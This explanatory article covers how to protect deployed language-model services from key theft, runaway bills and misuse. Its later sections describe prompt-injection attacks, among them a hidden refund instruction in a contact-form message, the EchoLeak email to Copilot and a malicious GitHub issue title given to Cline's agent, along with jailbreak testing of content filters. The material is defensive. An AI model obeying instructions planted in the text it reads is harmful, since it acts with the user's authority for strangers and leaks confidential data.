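Limiting the number of requests is a poor way to limit spending, because some requests cost far more than others. In a post on Google's developer forum, *$13,946 in unauthorized Gemini API charges* (2026), a small Polish taxi dispatch company reported 1,041,183 unauthorised requests, at an average of 1.3 cents each. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000 bill despite $7 budget* describes another customer, who paid for about 60,000 requests at an average of 30 cents each. The same limit on requests would have allowed over twenty times as much spending in the second case. A gateway can instead count each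 request against the limit in proportion to the amount of text it sends and receives, or to its price.

The taxi company's case also suggests that a rate limit set far above a customer's normal use can let most of an attack through. The attack lasted from 01:05 to 02:35 on 10 July 2026 and averaged 193 requests a second. About a third of them failed, in a pattern that the company took as a sign of rate limiting. If so, the limit still let nearly 700,000 requests through. The company's traffic before and after the attack was close to zero, so a limit of one request a second would hardly have affected normal use and would have cut the attack to about 5,400 requests.

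Attackers can also get around per-account request limits by creating more accounts, since ten accounts can make ten times as many requests as one. According to Google's report, as quoted by TechRadar, this was why one intruder kept creating and deleting service accounts. A second limit, shared by all the accounts in a project, prevents this because new accounts don't raise the total. Anyone who can create accounts should not be able to change the shared limit.

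### Alerts, quotas and hard caps

Rate limits restrict how quickly a program can make requests, so an attacker who uses a stolen service slowly can continue for weeks without reaching the limit. Quotas and hard caps limit total use. A quota typically sets how many requests or text tokens a program may use in a day or month, while a hard cap stops service when spending reaches a set amount. A billing alert notifies someone when spending reaches that amount but doesn't stop the service.

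Customers often mistake budget alerts for spending caps. Google Cloud's ordinary budgets, for example, send notifications without switching anything off. In the case Tom's Hardware describes, the bill reached $18,000 despite the customer's $7 budget and a separate $1,400 spending cap.

Tech Newsday's *Google Cloud users report API key abuse leading to massive AI bills* (2026) describes one way a spending cap can fail. Several customers said that automated systems raised their limits, in some cases to $100,000, while thieves were using their API keys. Automatic increases help a business whose product has suddenly become popular, but a thief's traffic can look much the same to the provider. Deployers can reduce this risk by finding out who or what can raise the cap and turning off automatic increases if the provider allows it.

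Another possible reason is delay. A billing system may take minutes or hours to add up usage, so a cap that relies on its totals acts late. A customer in Japan told of a bill that grew from $44,000 to $128,000 even after they paused the API, according to Tom's Hardware. Late accounting would explain the increase, though the report doesn't establish the cause. A gateway can act sooner because it counts tokens as each answer comes back and can estimate a request's cost before forwarding it.

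Spending alerts also fail to detect the start of a theft. According to Antipov, thieves test stolen keys with requests for a single token of output. These requests cost almost nothing, so they don't trigger spending alerts. The first alert therefore comes when somebody is already using the key in bulk.

The best limit for models a company doesn't use is zero. In 2024 Sysdig noticed that intruders, who had at first used models already available in a victim's account, had started trying to switch on others. An account-wide rule against activating AI services stops this, and a company that uses some models can narrow the rule to block only models that aren't on an approved list.

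### Estimating the loss

A deployer can estimate how much a stolen key could cost it with a short formula:

L = min(C, r × (t_detect + t_revoke))

Here L is the loss, C is a hard cap, and r is the thief's spending per hour. The two times are the hours until somebody notices the theft and the further hours until the key stops working. The loss grows until the deployer cancels the key or spending reaches the cap, and "min" means the smaller of the two resulting losses.

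In the formula, rate limits and model allowlists reduce r. Alerts shorten t_detect if somebody reads them, and a rehearsed procedure for cancelling keys shortens t_revoke, but C does not depend on a person responding.

Google's November report has the most extreme figures for r, with over 500,000 calls in under eight hours and nearly $1 million in charges. Antipov and Duggan attribute both figures to the same reseller and, it seems, the same victim. Sugue gives them separately, as "one incident" and "one case", which doesn't rule out a single victim. The thieves made about 17 calls a second and, if the whole bill built up in those eight hours, ran up charges of about $125,000 an hour.

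The first of these rates is well supported, but the second is doubtful. Muncaster quotes Google as saying that charges exceeded $100,000 "in a single day", while charges of $1 million were "cumulative". If one victim had lost nearly $1 million in eight hours, $100,000 a day would be a strangely low figure to give first. The second rate also implies a cost of almost $2 per call, about 150 times what the taxi company paid. That is possible with long requests to an expensive model, but high for an average over half a million calls. The bill may well include use outside the eight hours, so $2,000 a minute is best treated as an upper limit.

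Even that limit is too low to allow the costs TechRadar describes. It writes that they can reach six figures in six minutes, which would require nearly $17,000 a minute. The Google statement that Muncaster quotes gives the time as "a matter of hours".

Spending was slower in several other cases. The taxi company lost $13,946 in 90 minutes. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* reports the Reddit user's claim that a thief used their Google Cloud key to spend that sum in 48 hours, mainly on generating images and text. Duggan's firm had earlier written about a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, where someone used a stolen key to run up about $600,000 in model charges over three weeks. The table gives the hourly rate of spending in each case and the time it would take to reach a $5,000 cap at that rate.

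| Case | Charges | Period | Average per hour | Time to reach $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller case, if the whole bill fell within eight hours | nearly $1,000,000 | 8 hours | $125,000 | 2.4 minutes |
| Polish taxi company | $13,946 | 90 minutes | $9,300 | 32 minutes |
| Google's single-day figure | over $100,000 | 24 hours | $4,200 | 1 hour 12 minutes |
| Stolen Google Cloud key | $82,314 | 48 hours | $1,700 | 2 hours 55 minutes |
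| AI evaluation non-profit | about $600,000 | 3 weeks | $1,200 | 4 hours 12 minutes |

The theft from the non-profit cost the least per hour of any in the table, but it lasted so long that it cost 43 times as much as the attack on the taxi company. An alert that someone read on the first day would have saved most of the money. The attack on the taxi company was over by 02:35, so only an automatic limit could have helped.

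Suppose a thief spends at the highest rate, $125,000 an hour, and the shop takes an hour to notice and another half-hour to find and cancel the key. The shop would lose $187,500, but a hard cap of $5,000 would limit the loss to that amount. At the non-profit's rate, the thief would spend about $1,800 in the same hour and a half, which is too little to reach the cap.

The formula ignores the delay before a real cap takes effect. If the billing system lags by *d* hours, the thief can keep spending for that long after reaching the cap, which raises the maximum loss to C + r × d. With a cap of $1,400 and a lag of one hour, a thief spending at the rate of the taxi company's attacker could run up about $10,700, most of it after reaching the cap. The lag adds little to the loss if the thief spends slowly.

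None of these cases is typical. As Duggan points out, Google gives neither the number of incidents nor the total loss, so its figures describe large cases that it selected. Google also sells cloud services and, through Mandiant, incident response. Sysdig, which also sells security products, calculated in 2024 that an intruder could cost the owner of a hijacked account over $100,000 a day, and Google's cases suggest that this was realistic. The remaining figures come mostly from victims who wanted refunds and so had reason to describe their losses fully.

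The provider may later waive part of the bill, but a deployer can't count on this. Tom's Hardware reports that a Google representative initially indicated to the victim of the $82,314 theft that the charges would probably stand. The taxi company complained that one Google team had flagged its project for abuse while the billing review found "no evidence of abuse".

### When the cap stops the service

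A hard spending cap, once reached, cuts off everyone who shares it. If the shop's three programs share a monthly cap of $5,000, a thief who has the coding assistant's key can use it up in minutes, and the support assistant then stops answering customers until someone raises the cap or the month ends. An attacker with no use for the model can do this just to harm the shop. A lower cap limits the shop's bill but also runs out sooner, which stops the service.

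GBHackers (2024) warned of this lockout, and of costs of $46,000 a day or more, when LLMjacking was first named. An emergency block by the provider has a similar effect. In the forum post *Unexpected €5k Gemini API spike in under 1 hour*, a small company described a suspected hijacking that cost it about €5,000 and left its API access blocked. The company's own product used Gemini, so the block affected its service as well as the suspected attacker.

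Under a shared rate limit, a thief's requests can crowd out customers long before any spending cap applies. Suppose the shop's customers send one request every five seconds and a thief with the same key sends 17 a second. If the gateway admits requests in the order they arrive until it reaches the limit, only about one in 90 admitted requests will come from customers.

Giving each of the shop's programs its own cap at the gateway reduces this damage, and a higher cap at the provider limits spending if the gateway fails. If someone steals the coding assistant's key and uses up its cap, the staff's coding work stops, but customers still get help with their orders. The separate caps fail only if the thief has the provider's key or controls the gateway, which is a good reason to give the programs neither.

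An hourly spending cap lets the service resume at the start of the next hour, whereas a monthly cap can keep it down for weeks. The shop might normally spend up to $20 an hour and set the cap at $60 to allow for a busy sale. If a thief works undetected from Friday evening to Monday morning, about 60 hours, the loss can reach $3,600, and the assistant may fail for part of every hour. A monthly cap of $5,000 would have allowed a larger loss and then stopped the service until the next month. The deployer can use both, with the hourly cap to slow the theft and the monthly cap to limit the total loss.

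How low to set a spending limit depends on how much harm an outage would do. A shop can accept a tight limit because it can ask customers to email instead while the model is unavailable. A taxi company that needs a model to dispatch its cars loses fares for as long as the model is down, so it may sensibly choose a higher limit and pay someone to watch the alerts at night.

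## Purpose limits and content filters

Rate limits and spending caps restrict how much of a service someone can use, whatever they use it for. A visitor who signs in to the shop's website and sends ten messages an hour stays within these limits, even if they ask for a computer program or a fraudulent letter. To prevent this, the shop has to restrict what the model does with requests that have passed every check on identity and cost.

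Most deployers start with the system prompt. A kitchenware shop might use it to tell the model that it is a support assistant for the shop, that it answers questions about orders, deliveries and returns, and that it should politely decline everything else. Another company could turn the same general model into a language tutor with different instructions.

### How a system prompt narrows a model

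A language model writes its reply one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, and the software picks one of the more likely ones. The system prompt is part of that text, so the shop's instructions make the model much more likely to politely refuse a request for a computer program, though it can still write one.

If developers trained a model to follow all instructions equally, a user could cancel the deployer's rule by typing the opposite one. They therefore train models to rank instructions by who gave them. The software that assembles the model's input marks which words come from the deployer and which from the user. Developers train the model on many conversations in which the two conflict, and they reward replies that follow the deployer. For example, if the system prompt restricts the model to cookery and the user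 asks for help with a tax return, they reward a refusal. They also reward the model for following harmless user instructions, such as a request for an answer in French, because otherwise it could learn to ignore users altogether. The developer's own rules usually rank above both the deployer's and the user's, so a deployer can't instruct the model to help with weapons.

A model trained in this way usually applies the ranking to conversations unlike any in its training. But the ranking exists only in the model's weights, and no separate software checks requests against it. An unusual wording can shift the probabilities enough for the model to write the program anyway, and nobody can list all such wordings in advance.

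In *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, Pogorelec (2026) reports guidance from Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They warn that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden" and recommend applying the user's permissions when the system retrieves data, before anything reaches the model. In the shop's case, the order-lookup tool would take the customer number from the signed-in session, not from the model's output. The model can't reveal another customer's order, however a customer words the question, because it never receives that order.

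This solution can limit the data the model sees, but not the purposes people use it for. The shop can withhold an order record, but the ability to write computer programs is part of the model, so the shop has to discourage that use in the prompt, limit the form of the answers, or check the text with another program.

### Support chatbots put to other work

The Hacker News, summarising Google's November report, describes a spectrum of resource theft. The low end is manipulating customer-support chatbots into tasks such as writing code, and the high end is LLMjacking, in which attackers access the model directly. This ranking makes sense for a single visitor, who can use only one model within the limits of the deployer's interface, while a thief with a cloud key may be able to use every model the account can reach. But chatbot misuse grows once somebody connects coding tools to the chatbot,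 as happened to Chipotle's.

A system prompt can deter this kind of misuse even if it often fails. Suppose the shop's assistant declines four out of five requests for code. A curious visitor can rephrase a question until it works, but a coding tool that refuses most requests is nearly useless, and its users will look for another free model. If the system prompt were protecting customers' addresses, failing one time in five would be disastrous.

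The shop can add limits that work even if the model fails to follow its instructions. For example, it can have the provider cut off every answer at 300 tokens, since a reply about a late parcel rarely needs more than 200 words but a working program often does. Somebody could still ask for a program in pieces, but each piece would count against the rate limit. A length limit protects the shop's budget much better than its reputation, because a short insult or a fraudulent letter fits easily within 300 tokens.

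### Menus and structured answers

The shop may not need a chatbot. It could offer a menu with options such as "Where is my order?" and "My item arrived damaged", and have ordinary software look up the order and display a reply that staff wrote in advance. Visitors couldn't get this system to write anything else, because it doesn't use a model.

A compromise is to let customers write freely but restrict what the model can send back. The model reads the customer's message and returns only a category from a list of twelve, such as "damaged item", and the software displays the reply for that category. Many providers can enforce this format by blocking every token that would not fit as the model writes. Unlike a system prompt instruction to answer with one word, this prevents the model from returning anything else.

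Each answer can then carry very little information. A choice among twelve options carries at most log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, while a character of ordinary computer text takes eight. A visitor who found a way to make the model spell out a 2,000-character program through its choice of categories would need about 4,500 messages. The visitor can still make the shop pay for processing long messages, and the model can still pick the wrong category. The protection disappears if the format includes a free-text field, such as a "summary for the customer", because the model can put anything in it.

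Menus work badly for customers with unusual problems. If a woman's kettle arrives cracked and the replacement goes to her old address, her problem fits two categories and may need a third. A bank that offers six well-defined services loses little by using a menu, but a company selling a writing assistant couldn't use one. The shop that sold the kettle might use fixed forms for refunds, where mistakes cost money, and allow free conversation for questions about its products.

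### What a content filter does

Deployers who need to allow open-ended conversation can check it with a content filter. A filter on requests runs before the model answers, so a blocked request uses almost no compute. A filter on answers checks what the model wrote, so it can catch a harmful answer to a request that looked harmless. Many services use both.

Developers train a typical filter on examples that people or other programs have labelled as allowed or forbidden. The filter then scores each new text, often between 0 and 1, by how closely it resembles the forbidden examples. The deployer or provider sets a threshold, and the software blocks any text that scores above it. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026), a filtering service that Amazon introduced in June returns numeric scores for severity and confidence. The deployer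 chooses the thresholds and whether its application blocks the text, lets it pass, tries again or only records it.

Lowering a filter's threshold catches more abuse but also refuses more honest users. Suppose a shop's AI assistant receives 100,000 messages a month, 20 of them abusive, and the filter catches 95 per cent of the abusive messages while wrongly blocking 0.4 per cent of the honest ones. It blocks 19 abusive messages and about 400 honest ones, so only one blocked message in 22 is abusive. If the shop lowers the threshold to catch the one abusive message it missed, it may annoy hundreds more customers.

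A detection rate therefore means little without the rate of wrong refusals at the same threshold. AWS claims in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) that its filters help block "up to 88%" of harmful content in text and images. This is a best case, and the announcement doesn't pair it with a rate of wrong refusals. The new feature addresses a different problem by letting a central security team apply the same filters to every account in its organisation, including accounts whose owners would have forgotten to switch them on.

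### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published unusually detailed measurements of its filters. These filters target help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a much narrower subject than a shop's purpose limit covers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) begins with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what is allowed and forbidden. Anthropic's summary of the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of rules that allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

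The researchers had a language model write many requests and answers on both sides of that line. They added translations, paraphrases and versions in the style of known jailbreaks, and mixed in ordinary harmless requests. They then trained one filter for requests and another for answers. The researchers can change the rules quickly, since they only have to rewrite them and generate new examples.

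After each token of an answer, the second filter estimates

p(y = 1 | t₁, …, tₙ)

where t₁ to tₙ are the tokens so far and y = 1 means that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate passes the threshold, the software stops the answer there. Honest users can read the text as it appears instead of waiting for a check at the end.

Anthropic first invited outsiders to attack a prototype. Over two months, about 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most or all questions in a field. None of them got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One apparent success exploited a bug in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged an answer.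 The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

Researchers tested an improved version of the filters on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts. The share that succeeded fell from 86 per cent without the filters to 4.4 per cent with them. Refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The filters increased the computation needed to produce answers by 23.7 per cent.

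Anthropic then opened a guarded model to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025 and invited people to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did over the next two, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. Unlike the automated test, which used a fixed list of prompts, the public test let people learn from each refusal and change their next attempt.

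Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier to beat than a real service would be. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged throughout the week. On a live service, it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered the filters and retrained them to block methods that worked.

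### Judging the answer together with the question

Further tests revealed two kinds of attack that got past the 2025 filters. In both, the pieces looked harmless separately and became harmful only when read together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers who evade the filters get answers that are more likely to be wrong. On a test of difficult science questions, two such methods cut Claude Opus 4's score from 74 per cent to 32 and 49 per cent. The gap between the two results worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

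The main change was a filter that evaluates each answer alongside the conversation that led to it. This increased the compute needed for the checks by 50 per cent, so the work was split into two stages. A filter that uses little compute screens everything, and a stronger one examines only what the first flags. Since a flag at the first stage no longer triggers a refusal by itself, the first filter can flag many harmless requests without annoying users.

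In the final version the first stage is a linear probe, a small calculation on the numbers that the guarded model produces anyway while it writes. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight it learned in training and adds up the results. For a medium-sized model, Cunningham and colleagues put the cost at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for running even a small separate model. The probe and the separate filter also tend to make different mistakes. For flagged exchanges, the system therefore combines their scores:

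z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_filter

and refuses the request if z is above the threshold.

Paid testers attacked four successive systems. The researchers counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single method got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The table shows computing use relative to the last-generation system.

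| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per million queries | Computing cost | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Answer judged with question | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a cost saving, with the final version adding roughly 1 per cent to the cost of running the model.

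The evidence for better protection is weaker than the table suggests, because the final version's rate is based on a single discovery. If the final version were no better than the last generation, testers would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, and would find one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests. None of the paid testers found a method that got either of the last two systems to answer all eight questions. But experts outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version.

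The refusal rate of 0.05 per cent is 87 per cent lower than the 0.38 per cent published in 2025, as Anthropic says, but only about a third lower than the rate for the last-generation system in the researchers' own comparison. The final version also refuses slightly more requests than the two versions before it. Still, 0.05 per cent is low. The shop in the earlier example would wrongly block 50 honest messages a month instead of 400.

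These results don't measure how well a filter could keep a shop's assistant to its purpose. A request for a sorting program has nothing to do with weapons, so Anthropic's filter would rightly let it through. The shop would need another filter, trained on the shop's own definition of what belongs in a conversation about kettles, and would have to measure that filter's error rate itself.

### Filters on the 2026 models

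By June 2026 Anthropic was also filtering requests related to cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 9 June, explains that when the filters on Fable 5 trigger, an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in its place. An honest user who triggers them by accident gets a weaker answer instead of none. Mistaken triggers therefore do less harm, and Anthropic accepted more of them. The filters triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average, though not all of these were mistakes.

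Anthropic calls the extra caution in these filters a "safety margin". A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so the filters block some harmless requests along with ambiguous ones. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

In Anthropic's own tests of the filters, reported by the security news site SC Media, automated attackers tried to carry out hacking tasks over 400 turns of conversation and could go back a step whenever a filter blocked them. They succeeded in 5.4 per cent of cases, compared with 56.6 per cent against Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more realistic ones. About 100,000 attempts in a public bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak and two that worked only for particular tasks. In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic concluded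 that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

A jailbreak nevertheless led the US government to impose export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that both models returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocks the technique in "over 99% of cases". Anthropic could respond within weeks because filters are separate programs that can be retrained without retraining the model. But that figure is for a technique Anthropic already knew about, so it can't show how well the filter would perform against a new one.

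The episode also exposed a problem with counting jailbreaks, since their effects can range from a slightly better answer to help with attacking a hospital. According to SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic pointed out that the industry had no common way to describe these differences and proposed a severity scale from CJS-0 to CJS-4. The score depends partly on how much capability the attacker gains and how many kinds of task it applies to.

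In September, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Fable 5.1 that the updated filters caused fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but would still block some harmless work. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the programmer who blogs as paddo (2026) compared the published scores of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computer tasks, the more strictly filtered Fable scored 5.1 points lower because the cyber filters interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking. This gap measures the filters' effect on legitimate work more concretely than a refusal rate does, because it counts work the model would otherwise have completed. paddo also noticed that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on the fallback model, so a provider that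 redirects suspicious requests to a weaker model has to protect that model too.

Anthropic's latest release, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026), keeps the two names for one model. Fable has strong cyber and biology filters and is available to everyone, while organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. A security company that analyses malicious software all day would constantly trigger the ordinary filters, and no single threshold would suit both it and an anonymous visitor. The provider can use a different filter for each if it checks who is asking, but this also makes an approved organisation's credentials more attractive to thieves.

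### Filters that use the whole session

A single message often contains too little information for a filter to classify it correctly. "Ignore the files in that folder" is a normal instruction to a coding assistant, but a filter trained on attacks may misclassify it as an attempt to override the system prompt. An attacker can also split a forbidden request across ten messages, each of which would pass the filter on its own.

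On 29 November 2026, Amazon announced a limited preview of Bedrock filters that use the session as context. According to AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026), the deployer's application sends the system prompt and earlier conversation turns along with the new message. The service selects the parts relevant to that message and evaluates them together. Amazon intends this to reduce false alarms over ordinary instructions and to catch attacks that develop over several turns or arrive in tool results.

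A second check screens an agent's tool requests for connections to internet addresses that Amazon knows to be malicious and for commands that could expose credentials. It can also flag a request that would otherwise be acceptable but breaks a security principle given what has happened in the session. The application can then stop the request, ask the user to confirm it, or record it and continue.

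The preview is available in two US regions, only to customers Amazon has approved, and Amazon has published no detection or false-alarm rates for it. Cunningham and colleagues roughly halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities by adding context to their filter, which gives some reason to expect an improvement, but they tested a different filter on a different kind of abuse.

The design also relies on the application to send a complete and accurate history. If the shop's developers send only the last three turns to save money, the filter can't use anything earlier. A session also ends when the user starts a new chat, so if someone spreads a project over several days and chats, no single history will reveal it unless the deployer links the sessions through the user's account.

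Session length also matters when interpreting the published rates. Cunningham and colleagues measured refusals per request, while Anthropic's figure of under 5 per cent for Fable 5 is per session. A filter that triggers at random on 0.05 per cent of requests will trigger at least once in about 5 per cent of 100-request sessions, so two rates that differ a hundredfold could describe the same filter.

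### Why a low success rate can still be too high

Repetition helps attackers in the same way. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. With p = 1 per cent and k = 200, this is 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent, so the attacker has an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A filter that stops 99 attempts out of 100 can therefore be weak against a patient person, and weaker against a program, which can make many more attempts.

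| Success rate of one attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 4.4% | 36% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The last row uses the success rate from Anthropic's automated test in 2025. At that rate, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts.

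Applying the formula in reverse shows how much a test with repeated attempts reveals. The automated attackers in Anthropic's June test succeeded against Opus 4.8 56.6 per cent of the time over 400 turns. If the turns were independent, this would correspond to a success rate of 0.21 per cent per turn. A company that published the per-turn rate would appear to have an excellent filter.

Real attempts are not independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. A filter usually gives the same text the same score each time, so sending an identical blocked request 200 times achieves nothing. Similarly, if one attacker in a hundred knows a method that always works and the others know only methods that always fail, the average success rate is 1 per cent, but making 200 attempts instead of one doesn't change whether any of them succeeds.

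Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who finds out which requests fail can improve the next one. p then rises with practice, and the formula underestimates the danger. The public test in February 2025 fits this pattern, with no complete successes in the first five days and four in the last two, although the participants may also have needed that long to work through the questions. Cunningham and colleagues say that no defence is perfectly robust and that attackers typically find ways round defences that used to work. Testers who adapt their attacks to a particular filter have defeated many published filters, including Anthropic's first generation. A deployer should therefore ask a seller of filters how long skilled people spent attacking the current version and what they achieved, and give less weight to the percentage of old attacks it blocked.

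### How suspending accounts strengthens a filter

The formula also shows that reducing k makes a mediocre filter more useful. Suppose p is 1 per cent and the provider suspends an account after five blocked requests. The attacker then has about a 5 per cent chance of success with each account, and needs 40 accounts to make the 200 attempts that gave an 87 per cent chance before. Suspension also slows down learning, because each refusal the attacker learns from counts towards the limit of five.

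Filter mistakes cluster around certain users, so an automatic five-block limit can lock out honest people. If the mistakes were random, honest users would rarely reach the limit. At a rate of 0.05 per cent, a customer who sends 100 messages a month would get one wrong refusal every 20 months. But a pharmacist who asks about poisonous doses for her work may trigger a filter several times in a morning, and the rule would lock her out. The provider can count only blocks within a short period, give more weight to high scores, and have a person read the conversation before closing the account.

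Suspending an account hinders an attacker more when new accounts are harder to get. Opening 40 accounts is a serious obstacle if each requires a verified payment card, but an attacker can automate sign-ups that require only an email address. The freeloading projects that Hou and colleagues found already switch accounts when an allowance runs out. An attacker using a stolen key loses nothing of their own when the provider suspends the account, because it belongs to the victim.

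## Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Suspending accounts doesn't stop attackers who have no account. An agent reads text from many people who never sign in to the service, and any of them can put an instruction in that text.

Suppose the shop's staff use the assistant to clear messages that arrive overnight through a contact form that anyone can fill in. A stranger who bought a toaster as a guest sends a complaint containing a sentence that reads like a note from the shop's management and tells the assistant to refund the toaster. In the morning an employee signs in and asks the assistant to deal with the night's messages. The application fetches them and adds them to the system prompt and the employee's request. The model reads all of this and requests the refund. The refund software confirms that the employee may issue refunds, that the order exists and that the amount is under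 50 pounds. It then pays the refund, while the employee sees only that the assistant has settled fourteen complaints.

The stranger needed no password or key because the employee had already authorised the assistant. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) describe prompt injection as a way round authorisation, in which untrusted text causes an agent to act with the user's authority. They point out that an agent needs permission to open an inbox, but the inbox contains text written by strangers. The shop's software checks that the assistant may read the messages, but does not check whether it may follow instructions in them.

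The application marks which words come from the employee and which from the contact form, but these markers are tokens like the rest of the input. The model doesn't have separate parts for carrying out instructions and storing data, so a sentence that looks like an instruction, wherever it appears, can make the model more likely to request a refund unless training has taught it to discount such sentences.

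The shop can't simply train the model to ignore the messages, because an honest complaint about a cracked kettle is a good reason to offer a refund. The model has to distinguish information that justifies an action from an instruction to take it, and both are written in ordinary prose.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft includes its Copilot assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and its other office programs. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the company's documents and adds relevant ones to the model's input. The United Nations University lists emails, OneDrive files, SharePoint documents and Teams conversations among Copilot's sources. The emails include those sent from outside the company.

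In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security, an AI security start-up, found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, that let an outsider use this search to steal data by sending one email. The email carried instructions in what looked like normal business text (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025). If Copilot later retrieved the email while answering an employee's question, the model could put confidential details into its answer in a form that made the employee's software send them to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything.

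Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* states that the attack could leak anything in the model's input, including the chat history, files that Copilot had fetched, and the names of the user and organisation. Microsoft's safeguards included a detector for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a browser rule that blocked contact with unapproved sites. The researchers got past all three. The detector missed the email because the email read like a request to a human colleague. The other two safeguards were ordinary software with gaps in their rules.

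SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that the flaw had a critical severity score of 9.3 and that, according to Microsoft, nobody had exploited it in the wild. Aim Labs reports Microsoft's assurance that no customers were affected. Both claims depend on Microsoft's own investigation, but Aim's researchers, who had no reason to play the flaw down, did not dispute them.

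Microsoft took five months to repair the Copilot flaw. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that the company tried a fix in April and found more problems in May. It finished before Aim published the flaw on 11 June, and it made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft began removing certain links and images from incoming outside text, and reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot.

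These changes block the attacker's way in or the data's way out, but they don't make the model better at identifying whose instructions it is reading. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* (Willison, 2025) describes many other products that combine the same three things, which are access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

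A year later, the security company Varonis found a related flaw in the enterprise version of Copilot and named it SearchLeak (McCann, 2026, *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path*). Microsoft classes it as command injection, as it did EchoLeak, and has fully mitigated it.

### The altered Cline package

In February 2026 an attack of this kind appears to have reached thousands of programmers. Cline makes an AI coding assistant and keeps its code on GitHub, where anyone can report a problem. In December 2025 it had set up an agent, running on Claude, to sort these reports. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that the agent could run commands on the machine it worked on, so a stranger could get it to carry out instructions written in a report's title. It calls this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning direct use of the machine's command line.

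Cline had restricted the agent's permissions, and the agent couldn't change the product's code. But it shared temporary storage with an automated job that published new versions, and an attacker could use that storage to reach the job's publishing credentials. Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January. Cline didn't act until Khan made the flaw public on 9 February, and then removed the agent within 30 minutes. While replacing its credentials, Cline deleted the wrong token for npm, a service programmers use to install software, and left the exposed one active.

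On 17 February somebody used that token to publish an altered version of Cline that also installed another AI agent, OpenClaw. It stayed available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites a blog's estimate of about 4,000 downloads. Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

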